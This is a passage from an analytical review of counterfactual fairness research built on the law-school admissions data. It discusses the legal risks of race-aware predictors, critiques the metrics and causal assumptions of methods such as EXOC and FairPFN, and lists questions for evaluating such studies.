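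A school could reply that it is correcting a biased measurement, not favouring anyone. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, which predates the 2023 ruling, offers some support. It argues that lawyers should first ask whether a particular use of race in building a model is discrimination at all, because the law accepts some forms of race consciousness. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) maintains that the ruling concerns racial classifications in decisions about individuals. On this reading, a developer may examine racial effects when choosing between models, because that choice does not depend on any applicant's race. This would help a school choosing between race-blind predictors, but not one using the causal predictor, which takes each applicant's race as an input. No court appears to have ruled on a counterfactually fair predictor, but the legal risk is high.

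The policies that dominate a lottery face the same difficulty, because they set a different cut-off for each racial group. In the invented example with 900 applicants, no race-blind rule based on test scores produces both more graduates and more diversity than the lottery.

A school could instead use a race-blind forecast with weights a on GPA and b on LSAT. In the additive model, changing an applicant's race would change this forecast by 0.3a + 6b. Reducing b from 0.04 to 0.02 while keeping a at 0.3 would cut the change from 0.33 to 0.21. To remove the change, the school would have to ignore both scores or reward applicants for doing worse on one of them.

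The law is also unsettled on whether a school may choose race-blind criteria because of their racial effects. *Affirmative Action After SFFA* argues that the 2023 ruling strengthened the legal case for race-blind criteria that promote diversity. But a case that the Supreme Court accepted on 19 October 2026, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, tests whether criteria of this kind are lawful.

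The case concerns four selective middle schools in Maryland. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), pupils enter a lottery if they score well enough on standardised tests, and pupils from richer schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. A parents' group says the district designed the policy to disadvantage Asian American pupils, while the district calls it a colour-blind lottery. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented among those admitted relative to their share of applicants.

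The Supreme Court will decide whether challengers must show that kind of harm. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that they should not have to, and that evidence of a racial motive should shift the burden of proof to the government. (His wife represented the plaintiffs in a similar case that the court declined to hear in 2024.)

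The answer could matter for race-blind predictors that come close to demographic parity. If the predictions satisfy parity exactly and the school uses a single cut-off, each group's share of offers equals its share of applicants. Under the Fourth Circuit's test, no group could show the required harm. If the Supreme Court rejects that test, a school might have to defend its reasons for choosing the predictor even if every group receives a proportionate share of offers.

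The Justice Department (2026) announced on 1 October that UCLA's law school had discriminated against white and Asian applicants to its 2023, 2024 and 2025 classes, in violation of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. This is an agency's finding, not a court ruling, and courts sometimes reject the government's reading of the law. For example, a federal court in New Hampshire invalidated a 2025 letter in which the Education Department declared diversity programmes impermissible.

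## Judging later studies that use the law-school example

Researchers who have reused the law-school example since 2017 have mostly tested new methods of fair prediction rather than advised law schools. They need a causal model to measure how counterfactually fair a method is, and many of them took that model from earlier papers.

### From illustration to test case

Kusner and colleagues presented their law-school models as an illustration. They called such models provisional and expected to revise them if new measurements of hidden variables contradicted them. Later authors wrote with more certainty. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) used the knowledge graph to explain how to measure counterfactual fairness. In 2023, *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* took the 2017 equations for knowledge as "the true causal model" and scored predictors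 against them. By 2025 the graph was familiar, though the evidence for it was no stronger. Robertson and colleagues by then described their law-school graph as established, although it had two arrows that the 2017 graph lacks.

Some recent papers use the data without any causal model. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) divides 20,649 students into white (about 85%) and non-white, and tests a way of bringing the two groups' forecasts closer together. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses data on 20,800 students to predict their undergraduate GPA, which the 2017 paper used as an input.

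### Contrastive fairness

People who complain about a decision often compare it with another one, so *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chakraborti, Patra and Noble, 2019) covers three kinds of question. Was it fair to reject Dana instead of admitting her? Was it fair to reject Dana but admit Sam? Was it fair to admit Dana one year and reject her the next?

For the comparison with Sam, they require the predictor to be counterfactually fair to each applicant, to favour admitting Sam and rejecting Dana, and to do so even if the two had the same race and sex. The last condition follows from the first two, because if changing race and sex never changes either applicant's forecast, giving them the same race and sex cannot change the result.

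They also object that counterfactual fairness applies to populations, but the 2017 definition already concerns one person's record. Their better argument is that particular combinations of race and sex can have their own effects. In some communities, for example, race might affect whether young women can travel to a library in the evening. An equation that adds an effect of race to an effect of sex would leave this out, though an analyst could include a term for each combination.

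The contrastive fairness paper uses the 2017 graph with additive errors for its law-school experiment. It proposes training a neural network to minimise the change in a student's forecast when race and sex change. Its results table gives the "average accuracy" of four methods as 0.873, 0.894, 0.918 and 0.937. The last figure is for contrastive fairness, which is apparently the best method. But the first three are the RMSEs from the 2017 paper, where lower is better. If 0.937 is also an RMSE, the new method did worst, and about as badly as giving everyone the same forecast. That would not be surprising, because a constant forecast never changes with race or sex and so meets the training goal. The table includes no measure of fairness.

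### EXOC: a hidden cause of race

*Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* introduces a method called EXOC (exogenous causal reasoning). In the 2017 graph, race affects FYA directly. EXOC replaces that arrow with a latent variable, S′, that affects both:

race ← S′ → FYA

S′ is not a descendant of race, so under the lemma about non-descendants a predictor may use it. EXOC also adds a second latent variable, S″, which is a descendant of FYA. A neural network learns both by minimising

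misfit to the data + γ × average squared distance between S′ and S″

The analyst uses γ to trade accuracy against fairness. On artificial data modelled on the law-school records, raising γ from 1 to 2 increased the RMSE from 0.875 to 0.909 and reduced the unfairness measure from 3.9 to 2.8.

In the new graph, the direct link between race and first-year grades comes from a common cause, S′. This is a strong assumption about society, because it leaves out any direct effect of race on grades, such as biased marking. S′ could be the race of a student's parents, for example. A predictor that used S′ would then have the same loophole as one that uses the mother's race.

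The paper's mathematical argument for EXOC is also weak. It compares two equations for the outcome:

2017 graph: Y = αS + βK  
EXOC: Y = α̃S′ + β̃K

Here S is race and K is knowledge. Changing S shifts Y by α in the first equation but not in the second. However, the 2017 predictor uses only K, so α does not affect its forecasts. The paper acknowledges that this kind of analysis confuses the predictor with the outcome.

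On the real data, EXOC had an RMSE of 0.902 and an unfairness of 3.88, compared with 0.904 and 3.98 for the predictor based on K. Both differences are smaller than the reported margins of about 0.005 for RMSE and 0.25 for unfairness, so the experiment does not show that EXOC is better.

### FairPFN: learning from invented causal models

With FairPFN, Robertson and colleagues try to spare the analyst from drawing a graph at all. They trained a neural network on about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models:

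1. Generate a random model in which the protected attribute has two values and no causes.
2. Use the model to produce people's records and outcomes.
3. Delete every arrow out of the protected attribute, keep the same random noise, and produce the outcomes again.
4. Train the network to predict the second set of outcomes from the first set of records.

The analyst then gives FairPFN a real dataset and tells it which column is the protected attribute. It returns forecasts without further training.

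FairPFN still relies on assumptions about the graph, which are built into its training data. It approximates an average over many causal models, weighting each by how well it fits the dataset and how common it was in training. If two models fit the students' records equally well but one was three times as common in training, the more common one gets three times the weight, however many students there are. The training data included no models in which race has a cause, so such models get no weight. When Robertson and colleagues tried FairPFN on artificial data that broke this restriction, it behaved like an ordinary classifier.

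FairPFN also handles only one protected attribute at a time. On the law-school data it removed the effect of race, but its predictions were more strongly correlated with sex than those of an ordinary model.

Robertson and colleagues still needed a graph to measure fairness on real students. They took the 2017 arrows from race and sex and added arrows from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to FYA, reasoning that these follow the order of events. They then used a program called DoWhy to fit equations to this graph and generate each student's counterfactual record. By this measure, changing race moved FairPFN's predicted probability of a high grade by less than 0.01 on average and by less than 0.05 for any student.

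Comparing FairPFN with the fitted graph is a better test than checking a method against its own equations, because FairPFN had never seen that graph. But the order of events shows only which way an arrow could point, not whether it exists. FairPFN and the fitted graph both also assume that nothing causes race, so their agreement does not test that assumption.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared FairPFN with other models on fairness between groups. FairPFN was fairer than ordinary models but had the lowest accuracy of all, with an AUC of 0.695. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) The paper points out that part of the accuracy gap is expected, because FairPFN aims to predict fair outcomes but the test scored its predictions against recorded ones.

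### Every judge is a model

Since nobody can observe counterfactual scores, each study measures fairness against scores from a model that its authors chose.

| Study | Graph and latent variables | Students | Coding of race | Fairness measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 2017 graph with error terms | 21,790 | As in 2017 | None reported | 0.937, probably an RMSE |
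| *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* | 2017 knowledge graph, used only for testing | 20,412 | White, black, Asian | Distance between forecasts on counterfactuals from the 2017 equations | As fair as the predictor based on K, with a lower RMSE (0.909 against 0.932) |
| Bynum and colleagues | 2017 graph with error terms | 5,000 | Majority, minority | Equal opportunity to get each prediction, with race held fixed | All four predictors fail if LSAT counts as opportunity |
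| *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* | Knowledge, S′ and S″ | 20,412 | White, black, Asian | Distance between forecasts on counterfactuals from a neural network | Hardly different from the predictor based on K |
| Robertson and colleagues | None for prediction; a fitted graph with two extra arrows for testing | About 30,000, by their account | Two groups | Change in predicted probability when race changes | Below 0.01 on average |
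| *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* | Knowledge, estimated in two ways | Over 21,000 before selecting by race | Black, white | Gap between groups at equal knowledge | 0.9% of the original squared gap remains under one estimate, 20% under the other |

Measured unfairness can depend more on the model used to generate the counterfactuals than on the prediction method being tested. The 2023 and 2024 papers both tested a predictor based on knowledge, on the same number of students. The 2023 paper generated counterfactuals from the same equations that the predictor relied on and reported an unfairness of 0.019. The 2024 paper generated them with a neural network and reported 3.98, about 200 times as much.

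Part of the difference may come from how the papers scaled their figures. Both use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that forecasts must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the model with every input, they report distances of 66 and 83. Forecasts of first-year grades cannot differ by 66 standard deviations, so these distances must be on another scale.

Artificial data let researchers avoid the problem, because they write the true model themselves. In one such test, the 2023 paper gave the knowledge-based method a graph with some arrows reversed. The RMSE fell from 1.34 to 1.30 but unfairness rose from 3.07 to 3.79, so an analyst who chose the graph with the lower RMSE would have chosen the wrong one.

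Other recent studies obtain their counterfactuals differently. For its law-school experiment, *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* learns a graph from the data with the LiNGAM algorithm, after requiring that race and sex have no causes and FYA no effects. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, ask a language model to write counterfactual records. They say that their method needs no prior causal model, but also that its success depends on the causal model assumed in generating the counterfactuals. Every study in the table that reports counterfactual fairness has the same dependence on an assumed causal model.

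*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) treats counterfactual grades generated by DoWhy as the right answers. Its model predicted these grades with a mean squared error of 0.124, compared with 0.873 for actual grades. The main reason is probably that the model was given each student's actual grade when predicting the counterfactual one. A law school would not have this grade for an applicant. Giving the model the supposedly correct graph slightly increased the error on counterfactual grades, to 0.145. Neither figure measures how close the predictions are to what would really have happened to a student.

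### Why error rates do not match up

The number 0.873 appears in three of these papers as three different metrics. Kusner and colleagues report it as the RMSE of the predictor that uses every input. Chakraborti and colleagues call the same figure an accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report it as a mean squared error, which is equivalent to an RMSE of 0.934.

Other papers change the task or the scale. Robertson and colleagues divide first-year grades into high and low and report 1 minus the AUC. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* reports errors only relative to those of an unadjusted model.

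Comparing RMSEs from different papers can mislead, even when the outcome is the same. A constant forecast had an RMSE of 0.952 in the 2023 paper and 0.940 in the 2024 paper, so the test grades in the second were slightly easier to predict. The 2024 paper tested on a tenth of its students, about 2,040 people. With a test set that small, the RMSE would typically vary by about 0.015 between random splits, which is more than the gap between many of the methods.

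It helps to compare each method with the constant forecast from the same paper. EXOC has a lower RMSE than the 2023 method (0.902 versus 0.909), but it explains less of the variation in grades, 1 − (0.902/0.940)² ≈ 7.9% compared with 1 − (0.909/0.952)² ≈ 8.8%. A difference this small could be due to chance.

### Whether to keep using the example

The example has several advantages. Its dataset has five columns and about 22,000 rows, so anyone can rerun an experiment on an ordinary computer. Readers know what grades and tests are and can argue about each arrow without special training. Familiarity with earlier results also makes mistakes easier to catch. For example, someone who knows the 2017 results will recognise 0.873 as an error rate even under the heading "accuracy".

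The case against using the law-school data as a benchmark is stronger. The students started law school in 1991, and the five columns that studies usually use omit family income and the law school attended. A method that does well on these data has not been tested against the hidden causes that would affect its results in a real admissions office.

The data also contain too little information to separate good methods from mediocre ones. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* forecasts a range of grades that doesn't depend on the student's group. It measures how far each possible grade lies from the forecasts for the student's actual and counterfactual records, averages the two distances, and keeps the grades with a small enough average. Suppose these forecasts are −0.10 and 0.23 for Dana. With typical errors of 0.9, a range that contains the true grade 90% of the time would run from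 about −1.4 to 1.5. If grades are normally distributed, roughly 85% of students fall within that range.

Small groups make the problem worse. If black students make up the same share of the 20,412 students as in Wightman's figures, a test set containing a tenth of the students has only about 130 black students, and any comparison between black and white students depends on that small sample.

The example is therefore useful for teaching and for checking that code works. A researcher who wants to claim that a method would make admissions fairer also needs other data, preferably covering rejected applicants, the school attended and several measures of ability.

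### Questions to ask of any such study

1. **Did the method and the test use the same causal model?** In *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, the predictor based on knowledge was judged by its own equations, so its low unfairness score was almost guaranteed.
2. **What does the graph say about the causes of race?** In *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables*, a hidden cause of race may influence the forecast. A reader should ask what that cause could be and whether a school ought to use it.
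3. **If the method needs no graph, where do its assumptions come from?** For FairPFN, Robertson and colleagues put them in the invented training data, then drew a graph for the test.
4. **What does each number measure, and does the method beat a constant forecast?** Chakraborti and colleagues' 0.937 is either the best result in their table or the worst.
5. **Would the result survive another estimate of knowledge?** In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, changing the estimate raised the share of the gap that remained from 0.9% to 20%.
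6. **Which moral choice does the result depend on?** For Bynum and colleagues, it was whether an LSAT score counts as part of a student's opportunities.
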